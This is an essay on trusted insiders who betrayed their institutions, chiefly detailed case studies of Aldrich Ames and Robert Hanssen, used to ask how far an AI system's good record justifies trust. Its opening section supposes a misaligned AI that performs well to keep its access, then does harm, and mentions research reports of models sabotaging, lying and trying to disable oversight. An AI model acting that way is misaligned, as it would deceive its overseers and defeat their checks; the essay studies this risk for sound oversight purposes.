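# Long-trusted insiders who betrayed their institutions, and what their cases show about trusting AI systems

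## How institutions come to trust insiders, and why AI raises the question again

An insider is someone an institution has let inside its defences. Every institution needs insiders, because somebody has to read the secret files and pay the bills. Locks and guards do little to stop an insider who turns against the institution, because that person already has the access that a burglar or a foreign spy would have to work for. Employers or clients had trusted some of the most damaging spies and fraudsters on record for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow. Ana Montes, the senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba. Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, invented the profits he reported to his clients. Rita Crundwell, who ran the finances of Dixon, a small city in Illinois, stole from its accounts for two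 decades.

People who work in security have long asked how institutions come to trust insiders who betray them. The question has come up again because companies and governments now give AI systems access they used to give only to staff, and they tend to give larger tasks to systems that do well on small ones. The FBI learned so little about Hanssen from his years of service that it is unclear how much anyone can learn from an AI system's good record.

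### What counts as an insider

The word "insider" has two rival meanings. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the narrower one, "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Paul Martin used to head the British government's authority on personnel security, which means managing the risk from an organisation's own people, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. On their account, an organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, such as data or infrastructure. The insider betrays that trust by exploiting this legitimate access, or intending to, in ways that could cause harm. Someone who intends to spy but has not yet copied anything is therefore already an insider. Martin and Mercer extend the definition to machines: "Replace 'person' with 'entity' and the same definition works for AI." The wording does carry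 over, although "intending" is an awkward word for a machine, and they handle it with some caution.

Martin's old organisation, now called the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), long used a similar definition. In May 2023 NPSA replaced it with a much wider one, under which an insider is anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. NPSA gave two main reasons: people with access do harm by accident as well as on purpose, and a literature review had found that most definitions are based on access and leave out malice. The new wording makes everyone on the payroll an insider, whereas the old one covered only a small minority. In CREST's *Ten Top Tips on Insider Risk*, Martin accepts both meanings as legitimate and asks only that people say which they mean.

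In the wider sense used here, an insider is any person or AI system with legitimate access to things an institution values, and a betrayer is an insider who abuses that access. Access means whatever the insider can read, change, spend or decide without further permission. This wider sense is more useful for studying trust because institutions grant access before they know how the recipient will use it.

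### Four grounds for trust

Institutions trust people on four main grounds: vetting at entry, length of service, good results, and the word of people they already trust. All four apply in ordinary jobs, such as that of a bookkeeper at a manufacturing firm with forty employees.

Before a new bookkeeper starts, the owner of the business phones her last employer, confirms her qualifications and looks for a criminal record. Once she passes this vetting, he gives her a login to the ledger and lets her enter suppliers' invoices, but he still signs every payment himself. A government agency would also look into her debts and associates, but both sets of checks describe her only as she was when she applied. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected failures from intelligence agencies, banks and other guarded institutions for people who run nuclear sites. They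 found a remarkably widespread belief that staff who have passed a background check will pose no problem, and they give two reasons why it is mistaken. The checks often miss things (Aldrich Ames, a Soviet spy in the CIA, passed lie detector tests), and people who were honest when they arrived can change afterwards. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at a plant in Podolsk, Russia, for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

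After six years, the bookkeeper can approve payments up to a few thousand dollars on her own signature. She also still has the payroll login from a winter when she covered for a colleague, because nobody thought to cancel it. Security staff call this gradual build-up of access "privilege creep", and Martin and Mercer point out that it can happen simply because people keep old access rights when they change roles. Meanwhile, the owner has stopped asking to see receipts because nothing has ever been wrong with them.

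How much six or ten clean years should reassure the owner depends almost entirely on what his checks would have caught. Suppose one bookkeeper in a hundred steals from the first day, and the owner's checks have a 5 per cent chance each year of exposing a thief. After ten years without an exposure, the probability that this bookkeeper is a thief has fallen only from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If the checks had a 50 per cent chance each year, it would have fallen to roughly one in 100,000. The calculation also leaves out the bookkeeper who starts stealing in year eleven, whom checks in the first ten years could not have exposed. And an owner who relaxes his checks over time learns less from each new year than from the one before, though he probably feels surer. Martin makes the corresponding point about organisations in the CREST article, where he argues that the number of known cases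 mostly reflects the ability to detect them.

Good results earn an insider trust faster than length of service does. The bookkeeper closes the accounts on time and spots a supplier who has billed twice. The owner is pleased and also gives her the monthly reconciliation, which compares the ledger with the bank's own statement. She does it better than he did. But she now enters the invoice, pays it and confirms that the payment was proper, so the firm has lost its independent verification, the practice of checking an insider's account against a record that the insider does not control. The owner based this decision on evidence of skill. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides human trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Punctual accounts are good evidence of competence and consistency, but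 rather poor evidence of benign intentions and integrity. People still confuse these qualities. Bunn and Sagan warn managers about the "halo effect", in which they assume that an employee they like must also be trustworthy.

Then the owner sells the firm. He tells the buyer that the bookkeeper is the one person there who needs no watching, and the buyer, who has much else to learn, takes his word for it. She keeps all her access, although the buyer has checked nothing.

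Testimony of this kind can do real damage. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Before the attack, an FBI-led task force in San Diego had found his emails to a foreign terrorist and wanted an investigation. According to Bunn and Sagan, the Washington office that had jurisdiction read his officer evaluations, which were all positive, and interviewed nobody. A junior official there concluded that the emails were part of a research project. Hasan's superiors had heard him defend suicide bombing, but a bad evaluation meant a long, cumbersome process for whoever began it, and he was due to move to another base anyway. Their praise was mainly evidence of their own incentives. Several people vouching for someone is also weaker evidence than it looks if each of them is relying on the others.

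Each of the firm's decisions was reasonable. Checking takes time, most bookkeepers with a career like hers are honest, and Martin and Mercer say that high levels of trust bring an organisation benefits well beyond security. But the owner widened the bookkeeper's access and checked her work less often for the same reasons. Earned trust is both the access and the freedom from checks that an institution grants because of past conduct or results. With wider access alone, the bookkeeper could have done more harm but would have had a fair chance of being caught.

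### Three kinds of betrayer

Betrayers differ in how their disloyalty relates in time to the trust they received, and the five cases cover three possibilities.

Some people are disloyal before they join an institution. Montes had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. Vetting is meant to stop such people, and when it fails, everything they do afterwards adds to a record that was misleading from the first day. Montes could spy and still do excellent work by the agency's measures, because those measures covered only her analysis.

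Others, such as Ames, Hanssen and Crundwell, enter in good faith, or at least without any plan to betray, and turn later. Even perfect vetting when they joined would have found no betrayal, because there was none yet. Reinvestigation, which repeats the vetting at intervals, or a routine check on the work itself might catch them. The boundary between this group and people like Montes is not entirely sharp. Hanssen turned within a few years of joining the FBI, so he gained most of his seniority after he had first spied.

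Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders, in their sense of the word, turned after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. But an infiltrator backed by a foreign intelligence service may be better at staying hidden than an employee who drifts into theft. If so, the known cases understate infiltration, though nobody can say by how much.

Madoff's good results were themselves the fraud. His profits did not exist, whereas Montes produced real reports that her agency could use even while she spied for Cuba. Madoff's clients judged him by account statements that he produced, so each further year of steady returns made them more confident without giving them any more information. Only a record from another source, such as an outside party's confirmation that the securities existed, would have helped, because watching for longer or reading the statements more closely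 would still have meant relying on what he produced. Crundwell also falsified documents, but she did it to cover thefts from a treasury that really existed, so she fits better with those who turned.

Coercion falls outside all three. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by kidnapping the families of two managers, who then opened the vault together. Bunn and Sagan use the robbery to show that even completely loyal staff can become a danger. None of the five people discussed here acted under that kind of threat.

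### The argument about AI

Institutions already give AI systems considerable access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, describes models at work on classified networks of the US Department of War. It also describes GenAI.mil, a departmental platform with more than 1.3 million users, where staff can build AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) cleared to handle the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The memorandum compares this access with what Hanssen and Montes once had, and calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. The comparison of access supports only part of that claim.

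One reason to worry about trusting AI systems is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, could still be a useful product. Its goals might never conflict with what the user wants on most tasks, and a sufficiently capable system might do good work because that keeps it in use. As the system proves useful, the user connects it to more files, then lets it act without approving each step. People also drop their checks, which take time and keep finding nothing. A good record might therefore put a misaligned system where it can do the most harm, and until then that record could look just like a safe system's.

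Martin and Mercer make a similar point about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They suggest that users may over-trust a model that is usually right more readily than one that is plainly unreliable, and that a history of accuracy might then let one very damaging falsehood go unnoticed. They cite no experiment for this.

The argument has one premise about machines and another about institutions, and they need different evidence. The first concerns whether a misaligned system would behave well for a long time and then do serious harm. Pistillo and colleagues list troubling behaviour from research settings, including sabotage, lying and attempts to switch off oversight, but they accept that a model's behaviour in a contrived adversarial test may not carry over to ordinary use. Cases of human spies cannot settle this question, because Ames's desire for money and Montes's sympathy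 for Cuba are not evidence of what a machine might pursue.

The human cases are evidence about whether institutions widen access and relax their checks when an insider has a good record. They are relevant to AI because employers, clients and supervisors would also be deciding how far to trust an AI system. Martin's advice in the CREST article to "forget the rotten apples" also supports looking at the institution, since the metaphor places all the risk in the individual and ignores the influence of the workplace. The facts to look for in each case are therefore mostly about the institution: which of the four grounds it relied on, what it stopped checking as a result, and whether anyone still held a record that the insider could not alter.

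## Aldrich Ames: warning signs the CIA explained away

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for 23 years when he began selling its secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985, and he continued for almost nine years. His managers knew that he drank, broke security rules and did little work, but they still gave him posts with access to the agency's most sensitive files. Much of what the public knows about the case comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). The committee relied heavily on a longer investigation by the CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, whose unclassified abstract adds detail on Ames's postings and the search for him.

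### A middling career

Ames's father worked in the Directorate of Operations, the branch of the CIA that recruits and runs foreign sources, and Ames had summer jobs at the agency while he was at school. He joined full time as a clerk-typist in 1962, earned a degree while working, and then trained as an operations officer. The agency's psychological assessment rated him low on the qualities the job required. He was a loner, and an operations officer has to win over strangers. After his first posting, in Ankara from 1969 to 1972, his superiors thought he should spend the rest of his career at headquarters.

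Ames did better with paperwork and with sources someone else had recruited. In New York from 1976 to 1981, he handled two important Soviet sources and earned the best appraisals of his career, which led to his last promotion, in 1982. He also left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train, and apparently received only a verbal reprimand. In Mexico City from 1981 to 1983, he recruited few people and was often unable to do much work after lunch.

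His supervisors in Mexico opposed making him deputy chief of another Latin American station. But they did not object when his old supervisor from New York asked for him in the Soviet-East European Division, the most sensitive part of the directorate, and nobody told his new managers there about his drinking in Mexico. In September 1983 Ames became chief of the division's Soviet counterintelligence branch, which checked whether the KGB, the Soviet security service, had discovered or planted any of the CIA's sources. The job gave him access to CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide.

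The same thing happened at almost every later move. Managers seldom recorded his failings, and Hitz told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they would "pass him on with accolades to the next manager". Before Ames moved to Rome, headquarters told the station there that he was highly regarded. A senior officer later told Hitz's investigators that colleagues saw the transfer as a good way to get a weak performer out of headquarters. The man who approved it was one of the superiors who had found Ames unsuited to field work in Ankara.

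The committee blamed the directorate's culture, in which an officer who had completed training, passed a polygraph and served overseas was a "member of the club" whose fitness nobody questioned again. Ames told the committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, that he had never had patrons or belonged to an old-boy network. Both accounts can be true, because this kind of membership required only being admitted and staying. His results in New York also helped him, as did the supervisor who remembered them. By 1990 he ranked third from the bottom among 200 officers in his group, yet managers then put him on a promotion panel, which let him read the personnel files of a whole grade of operations officers.

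### The first sale

From early 1984, Ames had permission to lunch with Soviet embassy officials in Washington and judge whether the CIA might recruit them. This was an odd task for someone who knew the names of the CIA's Soviet sources. Senior managers in his division later said they had not known about it and would have stopped it.

He was also short of money. His divorce settlement and the debts he took on with it came to about $46,000. Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat and paid CIA source whom he had met in Mexico, had moved in with him. Because he planned to marry a foreigner, the counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job, but he stayed in his post. The committee dates the recommendation to February 1985, around the time Ames, by his own account, first thought of selling secrets.

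On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy and left an envelope for its senior KGB officer. He enclosed a page from an internal CIA directory with his own name highlighted and asked for $50,000. In exchange he described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The agency believed the KGB controlled all of them, so Ames reckoned he was giving nothing away. The KGB paid him on 17 May. He later told Senator Dennis DeConcini that he had meant to stop there.

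On 13 June, without any prompting, Ames carried five to seven pounds of cables out of headquarters in plastic bags. He gave them to Sergey Chuvakhin, the embassy official he was supposed to be assessing. The papers identified more than ten of the CIA and FBI's most important sources, and Hitz put the total for that month at 36 cases. Ames acted partly to protect himself, since the CIA's sources inside the KGB were best placed to expose him. No guard looked in the bags. The CIA had begun random searches at its exits in the late 1970s but soon dropped them because staff found them inconvenient.

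### Drinking and missing reports

Many people saw Ames drunk. Security officers helped him home from a Christmas party in 1973 and filed a memorandum that his supervisors apparently never saw. In Mexico City he was once too drunk to answer police questions after a traffic accident. A supervisor there recommended an assessment for alcohol abuse, and Ames had one counselling session, where he denied having a problem. The medical office did not ask his managers or the security staff about his drinking. One supervisor in Rome recalled that Ames was drunk about three times a week there, and in 1987 he passed out in the street after an embassy reception and woke up in hospital. His boss gave him an oral warning, and his superiors later extended his tour by a year.

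The usual excuse for Ames's drinking was that plenty of officers drank, some more than he did. This was a sound reason not to suspect him of spying. The CIA Inspector General accepted that alcohol abuse cannot predict espionage, because so many people drink too much and so few spy. But his drinking was still a good reason to keep him away from the names of secret sources, and nobody formally reviewed his fitness for that work.

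Ames's missing reports were a more specific warning sign. CIA rules required him to report every meeting with a Soviet official, but by July 1985 he had stopped filing reports on Chuvakhin. The FBI, which monitored such contacts, asked the CIA for the reports two or three times. CIA officers assumed that Ames was slow with his paperwork, as he had been for years. In 1986 CIA headquarters replied that Ames had had three brief contacts with Chuvakhin and would send details from Rome. He never did, and both agencies dropped the matter. The FBI eventually counted more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986.

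When Ames stopped reporting his meetings with a Soviet contact, the change stood out less than it would have for a punctual officer, because he had been late with everything since the 1970s. He later said that he had withheld the reports on purpose, because his superiors might have spotted contradictions or ended the meetings. Simply comparing the FBI's record of the meetings with what Ames had filed would have caught him. In Rome, where he met another Soviet contact, one of his subordinates searched the office database and concluded that he was leaving meetings out, but she told no senior manager.

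### The money

Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames took home $336,164 in salary and spent at least $1,397,300. His colleagues in Rome talked about his spending, and one knew that his telephone bills were $5,000 a month. The station's security officer raised the spending with the senior CIA officer there. But Ames had let people believe that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family, and that seemed to explain the money. In August 1989, back in Virginia, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house.

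That November a colleague told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means. This was an unusually good informant, who knew the couple well enough to know that Rosario's family was not wealthy and who also knew that Ames had had access to sources the CIA had since lost. An investigator found no record of a mortgage on the house. In January 1990 the Treasury reported two cash deposits, of about $13,000 and $15,000, and an exchange of Italian lira for $22,107. (The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates the deposits to 1985 and 1986, whereas a CIA memorandum puts one of them in October 1983, before the spying began.)

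Then the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors assigned him other leads. In December 1990 the Counterintelligence Center asked the Office of Security, which ran the agency's vetting, to reinvestigate Ames. The memorandum said his money might have come from an innocent source, such as his in-laws, a credit union loan, or an inheritance from his mother, who had been a schoolteacher. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was prominent and had once donated land worth several million dollars.

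An earlier case may have made the story of Ames's rich in-laws easier to accept. In 1988 the same investigator had begun looking into another officer who was spending far more than his salary, and after about a year it turned out that the money came from his spouse's inheritance.

The CIA had the legal power to request Ames's bank records in 1989 but did not use it until June 1992. Officials in the Office of Security later said they had not known about it. Nobody asked Ames about the money either. He expected the question and had a notarised letter ready in which his mother-in-law appeared to give him the house. Asking him might therefore have made things worse by adding that letter to the file, and only the banks had records he could not alter.

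### Two polygraph tests

A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as changes in pulse and sweating, while a person answers questions. In theory, lying about something important produces a stronger reaction. The CIA tested Ames on 2 May 1986, a year after his first payment. His previous test had been in 1976. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames said that his job involved recruiting Soviets and that he was worried someone might approach him in Rome. The examiner accepted this, ran the questions again and passed him.

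The second test began on 12 April 1991, as part of the reinvestigation. This time Ames reacted to a question about concealed contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped and told him to come back, and four days later he passed with a different examiner. The first examiner noted that he did not think Ames was a spy but was not entirely convinced, "because of the money situation".

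The polygraph examiners had been told almost nothing about Ames's situation. On the day of the first session, another investigator finished a thorough background check in which colleagues described Ames's spending, his open safe and his many Soviet contacts. One said he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy. The examiners did not have the investigator's findings, and the Counterintelligence Center had wanted the test to look routine to avoid alarming Ames. The examiners asked him routine questions about money. The security officer who assessed the background check saw nothing in it relevant to espionage.

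Investigators disagree about why the polygraph tests failed. Several CIA polygraph examiners told the CIA Inspector General's team that their colleagues had been too friendly, so Ames had no fear of discovery for the machine to record. That fits poorly with his own recollection of being "very anxious and tremendously worried" in 1986. The Inspector General mostly blamed the failure to share information and was reluctant to condemn the polygraph itself. The committee was more sceptical of the technique. Ames said he had used no drugs or tricks and had only followed the KGB's advice to relax. If this was true, the committee thought, better-prepared examiners might not have been enough to catch him.

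When FBI examiners reread Ames's 1986 polygraph charts in June 1993, they saw signs of deception about disclosing secrets as well. But they already suspected him by then, which may have influenced their reading. The CIA clearly treated a pass as much stronger evidence than it was. The 1991 result made investigators less suspicious of Ames, and that result and the report from Bogotá led them to pause the inquiry that autumn. The test may have had more value as a deterrent. Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known he would have to take one the following year.

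### The search for a mole

The CIA began losing its Soviet sources in 1985. Some went home on leave and never returned to their posts, and others had already been arrested by the time the agency had news of them. By the autumn of 1986, officials knew that as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had failed or run into trouble. In January 1987, the head of counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet division wrote that he knew of no Soviet case still producing anything worthwhile.

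At first there was an obvious culprit. Edward Lee Howard, a trainee whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983, had sold secrets to the KGB, and he fled the country in September 1985. But of 16 recruited sources that the CIA later counted as lost, Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more. He could not have known about the other six. (Robert Hanssen, whom nobody then suspected, had separately given the KGB some of the same names as Ames.)

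Some officers thought that each case had failed because of separate mistakes, though that would have taken an unlikely run of bad luck. Others suspected that the KGB was reading CIA communications or had broken into the Moscow embassy. The embassy theory gained support in early 1987, when a Marine guard claimed that a colleague, Clayton Lonetree, had let the KGB in. The guard withdrew the claim, but the CIA's investigators had spent months on it.

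The remaining explanation was a mole, a CIA employee who secretly worked for the KGB. The main argument against it was that the KGB would never endanger such a valuable agent by arresting everyone he named at once. This was reasonable but wrong. Ames's handlers told him that they regretted the arrests, and that their political leaders had felt they had little choice. The KGB then tried to hide that it had a mole, for example by having an officer tell the CIA in 1988 that five of the sources had been lost through poor technique. Newer sources also seemed to be surviving after the division restricted access to its files in January 1986, and some officers concluded that the trouble was over. But their survival was equally consistent with a mole who could no longer see the files.

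CIA officers were also reluctant to suspect a colleague of spying because of James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence there from 1954 to 1974. He had been so convinced that the Soviets had infiltrated the agency that he helped to ruin the careers of innocent colleagues, and his successors did not want to repeat that. The CIA Inspector General thought that by the 1990s people were using Angleton's memory partly as an excuse to play down counterintelligence.

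In October 1986, after losing most of its Soviet sources, the CIA assigned four people, two of them retired officers, to find out why. They studied the failed cases but made no formal list of employees who had known about them, although one official had pleaded with his superiors to "investigate it, not study it". A separate FBI team of six gave up in September 1987. From 1988 to 1990 the CIA's search almost stopped while the team set up the new Counterintelligence Center and worked on other matters. The agency had one junior investigator for all leads about its own staff, and his training course interrupted the inquiry into Ames's money.

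The search resumed in April 1991, when two CIA officers who had followed the case from the start told the FBI that they meant to try again. Each agency supplied two people. By August the team had listed 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and picked out 29 for closer attention, with Ames near the top, but the first letters to his banks did not go out until ten months later.

The answers showed cash deposits of more than $500,000 since 1985 and about $1 million in wire transfers. One member of the team had been building a chronology of Ames's activities. In August 1992 the investigators compared the deposits with his meetings with Chuvakhin and found that many of the dates matched. An inheritance or smuggling could have explained the money, but not why Ames so often made deposits after lunch with a Soviet official. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the information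 needed for this comparison had been available since 1986.

The FBI opened a full investigation of Ames in 1993. In June its agents found 144 classified documents in his office, most of them unrelated to his work, and in September they recovered a torn note about a secret meeting from his rubbish. To avoid alerting him, the CIA let him keep his access. A computer upgrade that November allowed him to copy classified files to disk. He was due to attend a conference in Moscow in February 1994, and the FBI feared that postponing the trip again would warn him. Agents arrested him outside his home on 21 February.

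### The damage and the reprimands

Ames pleaded guilty and went to prison for life. The committee traced the loss of sources to the affair, and the Soviets executed ten of them. Ames admitted giving away information on more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases. He may have received about $2.5 million. The committee judged that he had done more damage to national security than any other spy in the CIA's history.

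Hitz found no evidence that any manager had knowingly helped Ames, but he recommended holding 23 current and former officials accountable for the failures that had let Ames continue. R. James Woolsey, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent letters of reprimand to 11 people, seven of whom had already retired, and did not dismiss, demote or suspend anyone. The committee's members agreed unanimously that this response was seriously inadequate. There were reasons for leniency, since the blame was spread over many managers and many years, and the committee allowed that most of the faults were arguably omissions. But its objection has force, because omissions had allowed Ames to escape detection. Recording a colleague's drinking or asking about his money was unpleasant, and the risk of a letter of reprimand gave managers little reason to do it.

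Senator Howard Metzenbaum went further and urged the President to remove Woolsey. He complained that nearly all the letters of reprimand contained praise or excuses for the people they were meant to discipline. He also said that two senior CIA officials had given a plaque to a retiring colleague who had received one of the letters. Woolsey ordered both officials reassigned, a heavier penalty than he had imposed on anyone for the handling of Ames, and they chose to retire instead.

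## Robert Hanssen: a spy inside the unit that looked for spies

The FBI never gave Robert Hanssen a polygraph test, whereas the CIA tested Ames twice while he was spying and misread the results. Hanssen worked at the FBI for 25 years, mostly in Soviet counterintelligence, where his colleagues recruited Soviet officials as sources and looked for Americans who spied for Moscow. He sold secrets to Moscow himself, with long breaks, from November 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001.

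The main public account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), a 31-page summary of a 674-page secret report. The Inspector General's team conducted more than 200 interviews and questioned Hanssen at length. Hanssen is the only source for some of the story, especially his motives, and the Inspector General did not believe everything he said.

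### Three periods of spying

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 from the Chicago police. He was also an accountant with a business degree, and the vetting found no sign that he might spy. Espionage had fascinated him since childhood, and he had collected spy equipment and opened a Swiss bank account, but none of this came up when he applied. It might not have counted against him anyway, since many honest people are interested in espionage.

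After two years in Gary, Indiana, Hanssen moved to New York, and within six months he arranged a transfer from a criminal squad to Soviet counterintelligence. *Time* reported that most new agents there hated such work, because bank robberies and Mafia cases were the way to get ahead. Even before the transfer, he spent hours in the office's closed file room reading about Soviet espionage, and he worked out who some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources were. This broke the need-to-know rule, which lets insiders see only what their current task requires, but nobody monitored the room.

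Eight months after joining the counterintelligence squad, while on duty, Hanssen delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, and offered his services. The GRU paid him at least $21,000 over the next year and a half, and he betrayed a long-standing FBI source inside the GRU. In the spring of 1981 his wife, Bonnie, found him in their basement with a GRU message. He played it down to her, confessed to a priest (by his own account) and stopped spying.

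Hanssen first spied less than four years after joining the FBI, before he had built a long record of trust. The Inspector General thought that the personality he brought with him probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there. Earned trust explains more of his later spying, because the FBI kept promoting him and giving him access to better secrets.

| Years | Posting | What it let him see | Spying |
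|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Gary, Indiana | Little counterintelligence material | None known |
| 1978–81 | New York: criminal squad, then Soviet counterintelligence | Soviet espionage files and the office's counterintelligence database | For the GRU, from November 1979 |
| 1981–85 | Headquarters: Budget Unit, then Soviet Analytical Unit | Material from the whole Intelligence Division, and the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources | Stopped in spring 1981 |
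| 1985–87 | New York: head of a surveillance squad | Technical surveillance | For the KGB, from October 1985 |
| 1987–90 | Headquarters: supervisor in the Soviet Analytical Unit | Secrets from across the US intelligence agencies | For the KGB |
| 1990–91 | Inspection Division, then Soviet Section | Field office documents, and work against Soviet theft of technology | For the KGB, until December 1991 |
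| 1992–94 | Headquarters: chief of the National Security Threat List Unit | Cases of economic espionage and nuclear proliferation | Failed approach to the GRU, July 1993 |
| 1994–95 | Washington field office: computer squad | Computer projects for senior officials | None known |
| 1995–2001 | State Department: FBI liaison | Thousands of FBI files, through a linked computer | For Russia, from 1999 |

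The second period was the most damaging. In October 1985, soon after leaving the Soviet Analytical Unit, Hanssen wrote anonymously to the KGB, which he thought was more professional than the GRU and likely to pay more. He named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were the FBI's best Soviet sources. Ames had already named both in June, so Hanssen confirmed what the KGB had heard, and the Soviets executed both men. Over six years he also sold the KGB thousands of pages, including US plans for nuclear war, for at least $500,000 and three diamonds.

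Hanssen returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit as a supervisor in 1987, and told the Inspector General's team that the access had made the job "overwhelmingly attractive". He gave the KGB an FBI study of possible Soviet moles and told it that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a State Department official. The KGB then warned Bloch, according to the charges, which CBS News reported.

Hanssen broke off contact in December 1991 and said he did so out of guilt. The Inspector General was sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new search for moles.

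### Few checks in 25 years

The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen once, in 1996, twenty years after he joined. The investigators had no access to his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They did not interview him and spoke mainly to references he had supplied. Their job was to collect information, and nobody had to analyse it. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress* (2007), questions still came up about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, but nobody pursued them. The timing also helped Hanssen, who by then had taken no money from Moscow for more than four years.

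Hanssen never took a polygraph test. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division proposed random tests, but their superiors refused, largely because they feared that honest agents would fail. That fear was reasonable. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and the test wrongly flags one honest person in a hundred. About 100 honest employees would come under suspicion, and the test might still miss the spy.

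The FBI never asked Hanssen to fill in a financial disclosure form either, and he said a serious one would have deterred him more than any other measure. He kept up to $100,000 at a time in a gym bag in his bedroom closet, and paid much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. Like Ames, he had stories ready about family wealth to explain the money.

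Hanssen had the least supervision in his last long posting. In February 1995 he became the FBI's liaison at the State Department's Office of Foreign Missions, which regulates some of what foreign embassies do in the United States. FBI managers thought the job suited a supervisor who was bad at managing people. The work took a few hours a day, and he spent much of the remaining time watching films on his laptop, browsing the internet and visiting friends. In six years nobody evaluated his performance or checked that he came to work.

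Hanssen told his questioners that if he had thought the risk of detection very great, "I would never have done it." As a prisoner, he may well have preferred to blame the FBI's security, but his decision to stop in 1991, just as a new search began, supports his claim. His later conduct fits it less well, since he approached the GRU again in 1993 and resumed spying in 1999, both years when the FBI was searching hard for moles.

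### A computer log that nobody read

At the State Department, Hanssen had a computer connected to Automated Case Support (ACS), the system that had held the FBI's case files since 1995. He could open thousands of classified documents unrelated to his job. William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, led a second inquiry into the bureau's security. Route Fifty's *FBI study: Hanssen had easy access to case files* reported his commission's finding that Hanssen had used only his ordinary access rights on ACS and apparently had not hacked into any files. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* reported that the FBI had also failed to restrict about 500 sensitive cases properly.

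ACS could produce an audit log, a record of who had searched for what. Hanssen searched for his own name and home address to find out whether he was under investigation. He also searched for the places where he and the Russians left packages and signals for each other. The Inspector General thought Hanssen would have struggled to explain all these searches together, though an agent might look himself up out of curiosity.

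The FBI reviewed the log only after an allegation, so it could use the log to help confirm existing suspicions but not to uncover new ones. No allegation against Hanssen had reached anyone who would have ordered a review, and he ran thousands of improper searches without fear that anybody would look.

In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage case, a search for a mole. He was the mole, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer. The investigators had meant to keep the case papers off ACS because they did not trust its security, but staff had uploaded many of them by mistake. Hanssen had the suspect's name within a day. He later said that he decided to warn the Russians in order to save the man, and that the case offered him the excitement he craved. He was also deep in debt and hoped to make about $100,000. In July he wrote to the Russians again, and in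 August they paid him $50,000.

Regular reviews of the log would probably have exposed Hanssen during this last period, but they could not have prevented the worst of the damage, which he did before ACS existed. Kenneth Senser, the FBI's head of security, testified in 2002 that Hanssen had betrayed about 6,000 pages on computer disks and had got much of this material through ACS. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hanssen gave the KGB dozens of disks between 1985 and 1991, before the system was in use.

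### Breaches that managers excused

Hanssen's colleagues knew he was careless with secrets. In the early 1980s he told people in other divisions and agencies about Soviet sources and investigations. Soon after he returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit in 1987, he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was supposed to be questioning. Somebody reported this to a supervisor, who took no formal action. His colleagues tried informally to keep the most sensitive material away from him, but his official access stayed mostly the same.

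As chief of the National Security Threat List Unit, Hanssen broke into the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors and read highly sensitive documents about Soviet counterintelligence. Then he grew nervous and told managers what he had done, claiming he wanted to show them a flaw in the FBI's computer security. The flaw was real, which must have made his story easier to believe, and nobody questioned his conduct. He also told British intelligence about a sensitive investigation after FBI management had decided not to.

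FBI technicians discovered that Hanssen had tried to install password-breaking software on his office computer at the State Department. They sent a report to the FBI's Security Programs Manager. Hanssen said he had needed the software to connect a colour printer, and nothing happened to him.

None of these breaches went into his personnel or security file. The only formal punishment in the Inspector General's summary was a letter of censure and a five-day suspension for a physical altercation with a female employee. Like Ames's drinking, the breaches did not prove spying, as the Inspector General accepted, but they did show that Hanssen was unfit to handle secrets. Without a written record, each new supervisor had little chance of seeing the pattern.

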